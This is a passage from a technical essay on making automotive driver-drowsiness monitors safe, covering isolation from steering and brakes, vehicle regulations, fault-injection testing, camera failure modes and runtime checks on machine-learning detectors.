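| A warning brake pulse lasts far too long in traffic | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| A warning vibration turns the steering wheel at speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |

The ratings cover only hazards that the malfunction causes, so the rating for a missing warning depends on whether drivers are expected to rely on the warnings. A team that assumes drivers behave as they would with no monitor rates it QM, while a team that expects them to rely on the warnings rates it ASIL B.

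Either way, the monitor's safety level is well below the steering's. When software with different levels runs on one computer, the carmaker must either develop all of it to the highest level or show that the lower-rated parts can't interfere with the higher-rated ones. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls the first option an "ASIL lift-up". It is hardly practical for a learned component. The middle-sized network of Scribano and colleagues has 705,422 parameters, and nobody can review them one by one as they would review lines of braking code. The carmaker therefore has to isolate the monitor, and the isolating mechanisms must meet the level of whatever they protect, so a QM monitor beside ASIL D steering needs an ASIL D barrier.

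### Network messages

Many cars connect their controllers through a shared pair of wires called a CAN bus. Each message begins with an identifier, and if two controllers start sending at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first. Basic CAN messages don't include proof of who sent them.

At 500,000 bits a second, a message with eight bytes of data occupies the bus for about a quarter of a millisecond, so roughly 4,000 fit into a second. A monitor that reports its state ten times a second uses 0.25% of that capacity. If a bug makes it send continuously, its identifier determines how long other messages wait, because the waiting message with the lowest identifier goes first. If the monitor's identifier is higher than the brake message's, it delays the brake message by at most one message length, but if it has the lowest identifier on the bus, it can block every other controller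 indefinitely.

The simplest barrier is to give the monitor no way to send control messages. The engineer puts it on a separate network and connects that network to the rest of the car through a gateway, a small controller that copies messages from one network to another. The gateway forwards only messages on an allow-list, which might contain a single type of message from the monitor, with a fixed identifier and length, sent at most ten times a second. If the monitor sends a flood of messages, they fill only its own network.

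This isolation is only as reliable as the gateway. A diagnostic message left on the allow-list by mistake, or a way to replace the gateway's software from the monitor's side, could again let the monitor affect steering, brakes or throttle. An allow-list also can't block a permitted message with false contents, but if only the chime uses that message, the harm is limited to a wrong warning.

The end-to-end protection that lets a receiver reject damaged messages also makes it harder for a stray message to pass as a steering command. AUTOSAR's overview describes a limit in one of its protection profiles. Each message type has a 16-bit identity, which the sender uses to calculate an 8-bit checksum but doesn't transmit. With 65,536 possible identities and only 256 possible checksums, some message types share a checksum, and a receiver may accept one that a faulty gateway has misrouted. Engineers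 can avoid these overlaps by using no more than 255 identities. But because the checks happen at the receiver, they can only detect that a flood of traffic has blocked brake messages, not prevent it.

### Processor time and memory

Suppose steering software and a monitor share one processor core, and the steering software must run for 2 ms in every 10 ms. Ahsani and Khalaj measured 38 ms for a single model run on a Raspberry Pi. If each program must finish before the next starts, a model run of that length makes the steering software miss at least three turns.

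Reserved time slots keep the monitor from delaying steering, brakes and throttle. In each 10 ms, the operating system might give 2 ms to steering, 3 ms to other control work and 5 ms to the monitor, and interrupt the monitor when its slot ends. The 38 ms of model work then takes about 75 ms to finish. This makes warnings slightly later but keeps steering on time, which matters more.

A more flexible method is to give the steering software a higher priority, so that it runs whenever it is ready and the monitor gets the remaining time. But a low-priority program can still delay a more important one by locking something both need or by switching off interrupts. AUTOSAR's operating system therefore limits how long a task may run, how long it may hold a lock and how often it may start. It doesn't rely on checking deadlines for this, because the task that misses its deadline is often not the one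 that caused the delay.

For memory, the usual barrier is a memory protection unit, a circuit that checks each access and blocks any outside the program's own region, or partition. AUTOSAR's overview lists several gaps:

- The operating system doesn't restrict programs that it runs as trusted, so the monitor must not be one of them.
- Programs in the same partition can overwrite each other.
- AUTOSAR doesn't specify separate partitions for its own basic software when parts with different ASILs come from different suppliers.
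- If the protection unit sits inside one processor core, it doesn't check accesses by other cores or by devices that write to memory directly.

Direct memory access matters especially for a driver monitor because camera interfaces and neural-network accelerators commonly move data that way. Larger chips have an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which confines each device to its own memory. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) reports that researchers have hardly examined how the IOMMU affects timing, although programs compete for it too. The IOMMU can therefore cause timing interference even as it prevents memory interference.

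Restarting a stalled monitor also interrupts the brakes if the restart resets a controller that the monitor shares with braking software. AUTOSAR's watchdog can respond to a stall by resetting the whole controller or its main chip, but according to the 2024 edition of the overview, AUTOSAR has removed the option of restarting a single partition. To avoid interrupting the brakes, a carmaker can give the monitor its own controller or leave a stalled monitor off until the car has parked.

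ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, defines "silent software" as software that doesn't disturb the memory of other software. The term is unrelated to silent failures. "Implicitly safe" software also has specified timing properties, such as its execution time and freedom from deadlocks. A driver monitor running on the same chip as control software would need both the memory and timing properties. These are assured only under the conditions in the supplier's safety manual, so a carmaker that runs the monitor on a busier chip than the manual allows has to demonstrate them again.

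### Shared power

A monitor can short-circuit even if its software is perfectly isolated. Many driver cameras also have infrared lamps that draw current in pulses. If the camera and the steering processor share a voltage regulator, a fault in the camera can lower the voltage enough to reset the steering processor.

A separate regulator and fuse for the monitor keep an electrical fault in it from disrupting power to the steering, brakes and throttle, as long as the fuse or current limiter acts before the voltage falls too far. The monitor and these controls still share a battery and often a ground connection, and a hot monitor can heat a processor in the same housing. Part 9 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers the analysis of dependent failures, which looks for such shared causes. A weak battery is a hazard for brakes and steering even without a driver monitor, so the carmaker only has to show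 that the monitor adds little to that hazard.

### Warnings through the steering wheel and brakes

Some warnings reach the driver through parts that also control the car. *Driver Monitoring System (DMS)*, a brochure from the operating-system supplier SYSGO, describes vibration or sound as the first stage of a monitor's response. The vibration may come from a small motor with an off-centre weight inside the seat or the steering-wheel rim, and this motor can't steer the car. In other designs, the power-steering motor produces the vibration by pushing left and right many times a second. If a fault left it pushing one way, it would turn the wheel.

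When a warning moves the steering wheel, the steering controller keeps control of the movement. The monitor sends only a request, such as "warning pattern 2". The steering controller generates the pattern from its own memory, limits the torque and duration, and enforces a pause before the next one. Even a wrong request can therefore produce only one of a few known patterns. The torque limit has to be safe in the worst case the carmaker expects, perhaps a driver with one hand resting on the wheel on an icy bend. A torque that is safe there may be too weak to rouse a driver who is half asleep.

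The number of short brake pulses also needs a limit. A pulse that slows the car at 2 metres per second squared for 0.3 seconds takes off about 2 km/h. If a stuck monitor requests a pulse every 0.6 seconds and the brake controller applies them all, the car loses 1 metre per second every second and stops from 110 km/h in about 31 seconds, possibly in a motorway lane. A limit of three pulses would keep the total loss of speed under 7 km/h.

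A monitor that triggers a brake pulse actuates the brakes, even if the pulse is only a warning. Euro NCAP asks manufacturers to document which parts of a warning the driver hears, sees and feels, and where they are located. An assessor should be able to tell from this documentation whether the car vibrates the seat or uses the steering motor.

### The Jeep Cherokee

In July 2015, a magazine article described how researchers had remotely hacked a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment unit, which played music and showed maps but had no part in driving. The researchers could affect the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition, according to *ODI RESUME* (2016), the closing summary of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's investigation. Two days after the article, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

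FCA US reported in its recall chronology, *RA3/4 Improved Vehicle Security Protection* (2015), that a communications port had unintentionally been open to commands from unauthenticated sources. The radio's firewall rules were also wide open by default. An outside tester had found the weakness in January 2014, about 18 months before the recall. The mobile network operator blocked the port, and software updates closed other gaps. NHTSA reviewed 30 complaints and field reports, 26 of them from after the article appeared, and found no confirmed case of hacking.

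The case shows that a component's purpose doesn't limit which systems it can reach. A driver monitor with the same connections would have offered the same route. The case doesn't show that a crashed monitor is likely to steer a car, because a random fault would very rarely produce the commands the researchers deliberately worked out. Accidental faults are more likely to cause message floods, resets and missing messages.

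A 2025 recall of another Jeep shows that a small accidental fault can be enough to cut drive power. WardsAuto reported that on 10 October some owners of the Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrid lost engine power after installing an update to the entertainment system. The owner letter, FCA US's *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*, traces the fault to the telematics module, which handles the car's mobile connection. After the update, incomplete communication between that module and the hybrid control processor could cause the processor to reset. A reset on the road could cut drive power, and the recall report that NHTSA published lists no advance warning.

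Faulty communication with the telematics module was enough to cause the problem in these cars, because the receiver couldn't handle it. Nobody attacked the cars, and the module didn't need to send a false command. Allow-lists on the monitor's side wouldn't prevent this, so the control software also has to treat missing, late or malformed messages from minor components as routine and keep working without them.

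### What UN Regulation 155 changed

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cyber security a condition for approving a vehicle type. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page from the security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's elements "and their interactions", so it can't dismiss a radio or a driver monitor just because it has no role in driving. The threats the regulation lists include attackers entering vehicle systems through entertainment apps, flooding a CAN bus, and getting around network separation through unprotected gateways. The manufacturer must test its protections before approval. The approval authority must also verify them by testing a vehicle, although it may test only a sample of them, concentrating on the highest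 risks.

The prescribed countermeasures are fairly loose. The car needs measures to "detect and recover from" a flooding attack, but a bus that takes two seconds to recover may be acceptable for a dashboard and far too slow for steering. The manufacturer must follow good practice in security and system design to protect against bypassed gateways. The regulation requires neither separate hardware nor an allow-list, and it concerns attacks rather than accidental faults. Evidence of compliance can support a safety case under ISO 26262 but can't replace one.

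According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, and they have to pass security requirements on to suppliers whose parts introduce a risk. A company that makes driver monitors therefore can't obtain it for its product. The restriction to vehicle manufacturers may change. In May 2026, a UN working group reported a new sub-group on approving components separately, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A July 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), would add guidance for transformed vehicles, including the risks from new connections. This guidance could matter for a van converter that adds a driver camera to a finished vehicle.

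### Many functions on one chip

Older driver monitors often had their own small computer, with separate memory, processor time and often a separate power regulator. Carmakers are now merging these small computers into central vehicle computers. Nvidia's Drive Thor and Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride Flex, for instance, are single chips meant to run the dashboard, entertainment and driver assistance together. A driver monitor fits easily on such a chip because the accelerator it needs is already there.

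A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, can keep the monitor separate from steering, brakes and throttle. Each virtual machine gets its own memory and devices. But *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* notes that the virtual machines still share the last-level cache, main memory and system bus, so a hypervisor can't fully guarantee timing. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) makes the same point about partitioned chips in general and contrasts them with physical isolation, where each function has its own hardware at every level.

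In an invented example, steering software takes 2 ms on its own core when the rest of the chip is idle. When the monitor's accelerator on the same chip starts moving images through main memory, the steering software waits longer for its data, takes 3 ms and overruns its time slot. This happens even though the monitor never uses the steering software's core or its part of the memory. A rule that stops any task exceeding its time budget would make this worse, because it would stop the steering software.

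Engineers can reserve part of the cache for critical programs and limit how fast the monitor can access main memory. Some chips include a small group of cores with their own memory for the most critical work. The most reliable arrangement is the traditional one, in which basic steering and braking run on separate controllers and the central computer only sends them requests. If the whole central computer fails, the driver loses lane keeping and other assistance but can still steer and brake.

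### Testing the isolation

Engineers who argue on paper that the monitor is isolated can overlook a shared cache or a message between the monitor and the control functions. A fault-injection test deliberately makes the monitor fail and measures whether the control functions are affected. The following plan is for steering software that must run every 10 ms, and it uses the fault lists in ISO 26262 with invented limits.

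The engineers put the real controllers on a bench with a simulated car. With the monitor disconnected, they record when each steering cycle starts and ends, when brake messages arrive, and the torque of the steering motor. They use an external instrument for timing because a disturbed chip's own clock may be wrong. They then connect the monitor, run the rest of the chip at the heaviest load it would have in use, heat it to its maximum operating temperature, and inject one fault at a time.

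| Fault | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Freeze the monitor for 10 seconds, then crash it 100 times in a row | No steering cycle starts more than 0.5 ms late, and no control processor resets |
| Run endless loops on every core and accelerator the monitor may use, while copying data at full speed | The longest steering run is at most 10% above the baseline and within its budget |
| Write outside the monitor's memory, from the processor and from the accelerator | The hardware blocks every write, and steering data stay intact |
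| Send messages as fast as the monitor's port allows | No brake message arrives more than 0.5 ms late |
| Send correctly formed steering and brake commands from the monitor | The gateway forwards none of them |
| Send incomplete replies, or none | The control software keeps running without a reset |
| Short-circuit the monitor's power supply | The control processor's voltage stays within its operating range |
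| Request warning vibrations without stopping | Torque stays under its limit, and the vibration ends after three patterns |

Each fault also needs a control run, in which the engineers switch off the barrier being tested and inject the fault again. For example, they switch off the gateway's rate limit and repeat the message flood. If the brake messages still arrive on time, the flood was too weak to test the rate limit. After the control runs, the engineers should repeat the worst cases on a closed track, because a bench may lack the car's real wiring and electrical noise.

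An hour-long test with no late steering cycles doesn't rule them out. Steering software that runs every 10 ms completes 360,000 cycles in an hour. If none is late and delays are independent, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one cycle in 120,000 would be late, which still allows almost three an hour. One late cycle may be harmless, since the steering motor can hold its last command for 10 ms, but several in a row may not be. Doubling the test's length only halves this bound, and the test covers only the faults that engineers chose to inject. The carmaker therefore also needs to calculate the steering software's worst-case running time, which is hard when the monitor and the steering software share a cache.

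## Which failures does a timeout check miss?

Sawant and colleagues' drowsiness detector ran at a steady 20 to 25 frames a second, fast enough to pass any reasonable timeout check. It still had trouble finding the eyes when the picture was too dark or too bright, or when the driver turned his head far to one side. A timeout check can't detect this failure because the program keeps delivering results on schedule, even when they are wrong.

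### Wrong results that arrive on time

If a camera sensor freezes but the camera's software keeps sending the last picture with a new frame number and capture time on each copy, the frame counters and expiry limits that catch a hung model will miss the failure. If the frozen picture shows open eyes, PERCLOS falls to zero within a minute and stays there.

Sunglasses, masks and glare are more ordinary causes. Driver cameras use infrared light, which passes through many but not all dark lenses. When the eyes are hidden, a network that places points on a face may still put the eyelid points somewhere on the lenses, as far apart as they would be on an open eye. The eye-visibility output of Scribano and colleagues' network helps only if later stages use it.

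A camera can also move. According to Deans and colleagues, the aftermarket RVS-350 attaches with a suction cup 60 to 90 cm from the driver's eyes, at an angle of no more than 30 degrees. If such a camera slips by 10 degrees, any gaze direction measured relative to it is off by about as much, and a driver looking at his lap may seem to be looking at the dashboard.

Some drivers differ from the people in the training data. The RVS-350's specification rules out people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows, which probably excludes many older lorry drivers. Smaller differences, such as how wide a driver's eyes open, also matter. Euro NCAP's *Driver Status Monitoring* (2023) asks for evidence that a monitor works for eye openings from 6 to 14 mm. If the software assumes a normal opening of 10 mm, it counts an eye as 80% closed when the gap falls below 2 mm.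 A driver whose eyes normally open 6 mm reaches that limit when they are 67% closed, while one whose eyes open 14 mm reaches it only at 86%, so the rule is too sensitive for the first driver and not sensitive enough for the second. Calibrating to each driver, as Scribano and colleagues' software does, corrects for this.

Drivers may also deceive the monitor. Deans and colleagues report that people hang weights on the steering wheel to fool systems that sense hands by torque. A photograph of an alert face might fool a simple camera system. Drivers have little reason to do this if the monitor only warns, because they can usually turn off an annoying chime.

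### When the software finds no face

The software needs a rule for images in which it finds no face. The choice of rule matters at least as much as the face detector's accuracy, as these three invented cases illustrate.

| Rule when no face is found | Driver asleep, slumped out of view | Alert driver in a mask and a low hat | Alert driver checking over his shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the eyes as open | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
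| Count the eyes as closed | Warns | Warns repeatedly | May warn |
| Keep the last result | Quiet if the last result was "alert" | Repeats an old result | Quiet |
| Use head position | Warns if it can still locate the head | Works, but can't detect closed eyes | Quiet if the turn is short |
| Report itself unavailable | Failure notice | Failure notice | Failure notice, unless there is a delay |

Counting the eyes as open is the worst choice for a drowsiness monitor, because the monitor then gives no warning when the driver most needs one. A programmer can easily make this choice accidentally by adding up closed-eye frames and ignoring the rest.

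Some suppliers told Deans and colleagues that their systems fall back on head position when something blocks the view of the driver's eyes. This keeps part of the distraction warning working, but a driver can fall asleep with his head against the headrest. If the software then reports "alert" rather than "eyes not visible", the fallback hides the loss of the drowsiness warning.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention. As Deans and colleagues describe it, the car has to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, have each confirmed his availability within the last 30 seconds. A missing face therefore can't count as evidence that he is available. The rule suits a car that may soon hand back control, but a warning-only monitor that chimed whenever it lacked two signs would annoy many drivers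 whose hats hide those signs.

A better rule for a warning-only monitor uses what happened just before the face disappeared. If the head sank out of the picture over about a second, the monitor should warn at once. If it can still detect the face but not the eyes, it should use head position and tell the driver that drowsiness detection is off. If the whole picture went dark from one frame to the next, the camera is the likely cause, and the monitor should report that it is unavailable. If it can't distinguish these cases, it can wait a few seconds in case the driver has only turned their head, then report that it is unavailable if the face hasn't returned.

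Euro NCAP's 2023 guidance sorts conditions in a similar way. The monitor must work for all skin tones, by day and night, and with clear glasses, ordinary sunglasses and short beards. It may lose performance in the following conditions, but must inform the driver when it does: face masks, hats, a fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up, beards longer than 150 mm, sunglasses that let through less than 15% of the light, or a hand at the top of the steering wheel. For eating, laughing, sneezing and similar behaviour, the manufacturer only has to report the effect. According to Deans and colleagues, the 2026 version requires the monitor to keep working while the driver talks.

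### Checks on the picture and the car

A frame-change test catches a frozen camera. Electronic noise makes every real picture slightly different, even in a parked car, so two identical pictures in a row point to a fault. The software can compare a short checksum of each picture with those from the last few seconds, which also catches a repeating loop. A stronger test is to switch the infrared lamp off for one frame and check that the picture gets darker. A stored picture won't get darker, but in strong sunlight the change in a real picture may be too small to measure.

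Obscuration detection checks for a covered or dirty lens. A sleeve or sticker leaves a picture with few edges and little contrast, while a greasy film blurs the edges. Fixed parts of the cabin, such as the door pillar, make good reference points. If they disappear, something is blocking the lens. If they have all moved by the same amount, the camera has shifted and needs recalibrating.

Some results are implausible given what the car is doing. A car at 110 km/h has someone in the driver's seat, so a long run of "no face" results at that speed means the monitor has failed or the driver has slumped. A minute of open eyes without a blink suggests a frozen picture, a photograph, or eyelid points that the monitor has mistakenly placed on a pair of sunglasses.

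Steering gives evidence of drowsiness that doesn't depend on the camera. The EU drowsiness rule, which Deans and colleagues quote, lists two signs: the driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car's position in its lane varies more. If the camera reports an alert driver while both signs are present, the software shouldn't trust the camera. But side winds and bumpy roads also change how people steer, and the method works poorly at city speeds and not at all when lane-keeping assistance is steering.

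Another option is a second, simpler detector, for example one that only finds the outline of the head. If each detector misses 5% of faces and the misses are unrelated, both fail together in 0.25% of images. If low sun blinds both, they could fail together in up to 5% of images, and at that limit the second detector adds nothing. Two detectors that share a camera are closer to failing together than to failing independently, so steering data usually help more than a second detector.

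*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind in an automated vehicle. One monitor checks for disagreements between different perception models, and another for unfamiliar scenes. Both worked in a first evaluation, but it was qualitative, tested each monitor separately, and didn't test the automatic switch to a fallback system.

### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Most networks attach a confidence score to each result. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the network is right, so that about 90 of every 100 results with a score of 0.9 are correct. Engineers measure this on labelled pictures that weren't used to train the network, then rescale the scores to match. The monitor can then discard results below a chosen score. But calibration only holds for drivers and lighting similar to those in the labelled pictures, so the scores are least reliable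 in unfamiliar conditions, where they would be most useful.

A detector's confidence is also a poor guide to what it has missed. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested this on a detector that finds road users in laser scans. Using low confidence as the alarm gave an AUROC of 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. The result is probably below 0.5 because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and the detector gives at least one of them a high confidence score.

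Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ too much from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple version on software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The detector calculates each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. It flags the picture if any of these values is extreme compared with the training pictures.

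They combined this monitor with two others. One checks known operating conditions, in this case whether the aircraft is within the normal approach path. The other records the ranges of the network's internal values that accompany correct detections in training, and flags any detection whose values fall outside them. The runway detector made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test pictures. Together, the three monitors caught about half of these errors but also rejected 39% of the pictures that the detector had got right.

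Dario and colleagues then deliberately damaged the pictures. With mild random noise, the picture statistics flagged 99.8% of all images, which caught every error but also rejected nearly every picture on which the detector was right. With a medium "frosted" blur, the detector made errors on 38.6% of the pictures, and the statistics missed most of those errors. With heavy noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of the pictures, and the monitor inside the network caught only about one failure in 17. Simple picture statistics are therefore worth running first, since they take little computation and catch gross damage that a more sophisticated monitor can miss.

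A detector can be wrong even when its input is familiar. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) shows this with a detector that looks for people in photographs. On ordinary photographs, which were familiar to the detector, three methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs predicted its misses with an AUROC between 0.525 and 0.543, hardly better than guessing.

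Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own monitor on labelled examples of misses. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model. The monitor converts each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers, and is trained so that the two vectors point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it hasn't. This raised the AUROC to 0.929. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. In rain, snow and fog the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The comparison with the other three methods isn't quite fair, because they weren't trained on examples of failures. Running DINO on every image also takes a lot of computing, so Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames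 of a video.

None of these experiments used a driver camera. The same methods may work better in a cabin, which varies less than a road and has one face in roughly the same place, but a supplier would have to measure that.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 1% of inputs are failures, and that a check catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the good inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are failures and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 95 of the 590 flags are real:

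$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 16\%$$

At 30 frames a second, this check would raise over 5,000 false flags an hour. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% for half of its flags to be real. If 20% of inputs were failures, though, 83% of the same check's flags would be real. So a check that looks good on a test set full of sunglasses and glare can be nearly useless on an ordinary commute, where failures are rarer.

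Failure rates were high in the experiments on runways and laser scans, yet most flags were still false. The last column below is calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Inputs with errors | Errors caught | Good inputs flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues, all three monitors | 20% | 48% | 39% | 24% |
| Dario and colleagues, inside the network only | 20% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
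| Yatbaz and colleagues, set to catch half the errors | 15% | 50% | 24% | 27% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, set to catch nearly all | 15% | 95% | 76% | 18% |

If inputs were flagged at random, 20% of the flagged runway pictures and 15% of the flagged laser scans would involve an error. When the monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues is at its most sensitive setting, a flag raises the probability of an error from about 15% to 18%, which is hardly worth acting on.

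The harm a false flag does depends on what it triggers. If it only removes one frame from the PERCLOS window, a 5% false-alarm rate discards 5% of the good data, which leaves more than enough for the monitor to work. But a failure notice that came on with every flag would be useless.

The same arithmetic applies to the drowsiness warnings. Deans and colleagues report that Euro NCAP's 2026 guidance accepts a detection rate of 40% for drowsiness and one false alert per two hours of driving. If a driver became drowsy once in 50 hours, a monitor at those limits would give 25 false alerts and an average of 0.4 real ones, so about one alert in 64 would be real. For microsleeps, the guidance accepts one false alert per 100 hours. With the same detection rate and one microsleep in 50 hours, 44% of alerts would be real.

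### Pooling evidence over time

The usual remedy is to act only on several flags in a row. If frames were independent, requiring three would cut the false-alarm rate in the first example from 5% to 0.0125%, and about 99% of the remaining alarms would be real.

Consecutive frames aren't independent, because sunglasses that confuse the check in one frame are still there 33 milliseconds later. If each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and each real flag a 99% chance, three false flags in a row occur about 4% of the time. The share of alarms that are real then rises only from 16% to 19%.

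A standard approximation gives the number of independent observations that $n$ frames are worth for estimating an average, if neighbouring frames have a correlation of $\rho$ that dies away steadily with distance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n \, \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.99, the 1,800 frames in a minute carry about as much information as nine independent observations. A program that treats them as 1,800 independent observations will underestimate its uncertainty by a wide margin. Doubling the frame rate won't help much, because consecutive frames will be even more alike.

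Yatbaz and colleagues found that pooling four laser scans over 1.5 seconds, instead of using one, raised the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. When the monitor had to catch 95% of errors, it wrongly flagged 76% of good frames with four scans and 82% with one. In a separate comparison, windows of up to eight scans had almost the same AUROC as windows of two.

Pooling still removes brief errors, such as a blink that the software reads as closed eyes or a flash of sun between trees, but it can't remove an error that lasts the whole drive. To detect that kind of error, the monitor needs either evidence that fails for other reasons, such as steering, or a change in conditions. If the monitor has reported "eyes closed" for five minutes and recovers as soon as the car enters a tunnel, the sun probably caused the error.

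### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a crashed program or a short circuit. A monitor that can't see through sunglasses may have no malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It deals with hazards caused by an inadequate specification or by the limits of what a system can do, and with reasonably foreseeable misuse.

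Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a limit of the system leads to dangerous behaviour. For a driver monitor, one triggering condition is a pair of lenses that blocks infrared light. The camera can't see the eyelids (the limit), so the monitor stays silent while the driver falls asleep (the dangerous behaviour). The engineers can improve the function, for example with a second camera, or they can restrict it and tell the driver when it isn't working. Holding up a photograph to the camera, or driving on while exhausted because one trusts the chime, counts as foreseeable misuse.

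The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Testing can address the known hazardous ones. The unknown hazardous ones are harder, and engineers have to look for them by driving a lot, trying unusual combinations of conditions and monitoring cars after they go on sale. A carmaker that has tested sunglasses and low sun separately may still not know how the system performs when a driver with narrow eyes wears sunglasses in low sun.

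ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers specify, check and maintain training data much as they do code. For a driver monitor, they must state which ages, skin tones, eye shapes and eyewear the data must cover, then check that it does. The specification also covers monitoring during use and the argument that all this evidence shows the system is safe enough. It does not set a percentage of drowsy drivers that a monitor must catch, so the carmaker has to choose a figure and defend it.

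Evidence that covers a wide range of drivers is hard to get. In a 2022 study for the European Commission (*Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*), Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues could not propose an approval test for distraction warnings that covered a wide enough population. They recommended spot checks under normal conditions, with the manufacturer supplying evidence for a representative part of the European population.

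According to Deans and colleagues, the EU rule on drowsiness warnings requires the manufacturer to test at least ten people. If a monitor works for ten randomly chosen drivers, engineers can be 95% confident only that it fails for fewer than 26% of all drivers. To get that figure below 1%, they would have to test 299 drivers without a failure.

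## Does losing the warnings leave the driver no worse off than having no monitor?

Engineers who treat silence as a safe default argue that a driver who loses the warnings faces the same risk he would face with no monitor, and that the car therefore needn't slow down or stop when the warnings fail.

The argument has four premises:

1. The driver takes no more risks with the monitor than he would without it.
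2. He is as good at noticing his own sleepiness as he was before he had it.
3. He knows that the warnings have stopped.
4. No other function in the car was using the monitor's output.

The third premise matters only if one of the first two is false. A driver whose habits and judgement never changed loses nothing by not knowing that the monitor has failed. If a driver has come to rely on the monitor, a failure notice gives him the chance to go back to his old habits, but it can't restore a skill he has lost.

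An engineer can check the fourth premise from the car's design, and it is often false. Deans and colleagues report that Euro NCAP encourages carmakers to make collision warnings and emergency braking react at least 200 milliseconds earlier when the driver seems drowsy or distracted. A car at 110 km/h travels 6 metres in that time. If the monitor stalls and the braking returns to its ordinary timing, the driver is still no worse off than in a car with no monitor. But he may be worse off if he was supervising steering and speed assistance that depended on the monitor. The other three premises are about how people behave, so they need evidence from drivers.

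### How much extra drowsy driving would cancel the benefit

A simple, purely illustrative model shows how reliance and outages combine. The sensitivity is the minimum in the EU rule on drowsiness warnings, and the other values are invented.

$$R = (1+d)(1-a\,s\,e)$$

Here $R$ is the driver's risk of a drowsiness crash relative to having no monitor, and $d$ is the extra drowsy driving he does because he relies on the monitor. The warnings avert a share $a\,s\,e$ of the crashes, where $a$ is the share of the time that the monitor works, $s$ is the share of drowsy episodes it detects, and $e$ is the chance that a warning averts the crash.

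Suppose the monitor always works, detects 40% of drowsy episodes and averts half the crashes that would have followed. It then prevents 20% of drowsiness crashes. A driver who would otherwise spend 20 hours a year driving drowsy breaks even at 25 hours, since 25 × 0.8 = 20. The general formula for the break-even point is

$$d^{*} = \frac{a\,s\,e}{1-a\,s\,e}$$

which gives 25% in this case. If the monitor works only 90% of the time, the break-even point falls to about 22%.

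The table separates the hours when the monitor works from the hours when it doesn't. The last two rows are averages for a monitor that works 90% of the time.

| Situation | No extra drowsy driving | 10% extra | 30% extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor working | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Outage the driver doesn't know about | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Outage he knows about, and he reverts to old habits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
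| Average, if he never knows | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Average, if he always knows and reverts | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.04 |

If the car announces every outage and the driver always goes back to driving as they would without a monitor, the risk during outages is the same as the baseline risk. The break-even point is then 25% however often the monitor fails, and frequent failures make the monitor less useful but can't make it harmful.

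The result depends heavily on the invented values. If outages are more common at night, when most drowsy driving happens, the relevant $a$ is the share of drowsy hours that the monitor covers. A monitor that works 90% of the time overall but only 70% when the driver is drowsy has a break-even point of 16%. For the older drivers in Abe's review, whose PERCLOS didn't rise after a night without sleep, $s$ could be far below 0.4. If it were 0.1, 5% extra drowsy driving would cancel the benefit even with no outages. The model also gives every drowsy hour the same risk. The extra hours probably come at the end of a journey, when the driver is sleepiest, so the real break-even point may be lower.

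The least certain number is $e$. In the laboratory test with four sleep-deprived men, the alerts barely helped after the minute in which they came. If a warning averts the crash only one time in five, the break-even point drops from 25% to 9%.

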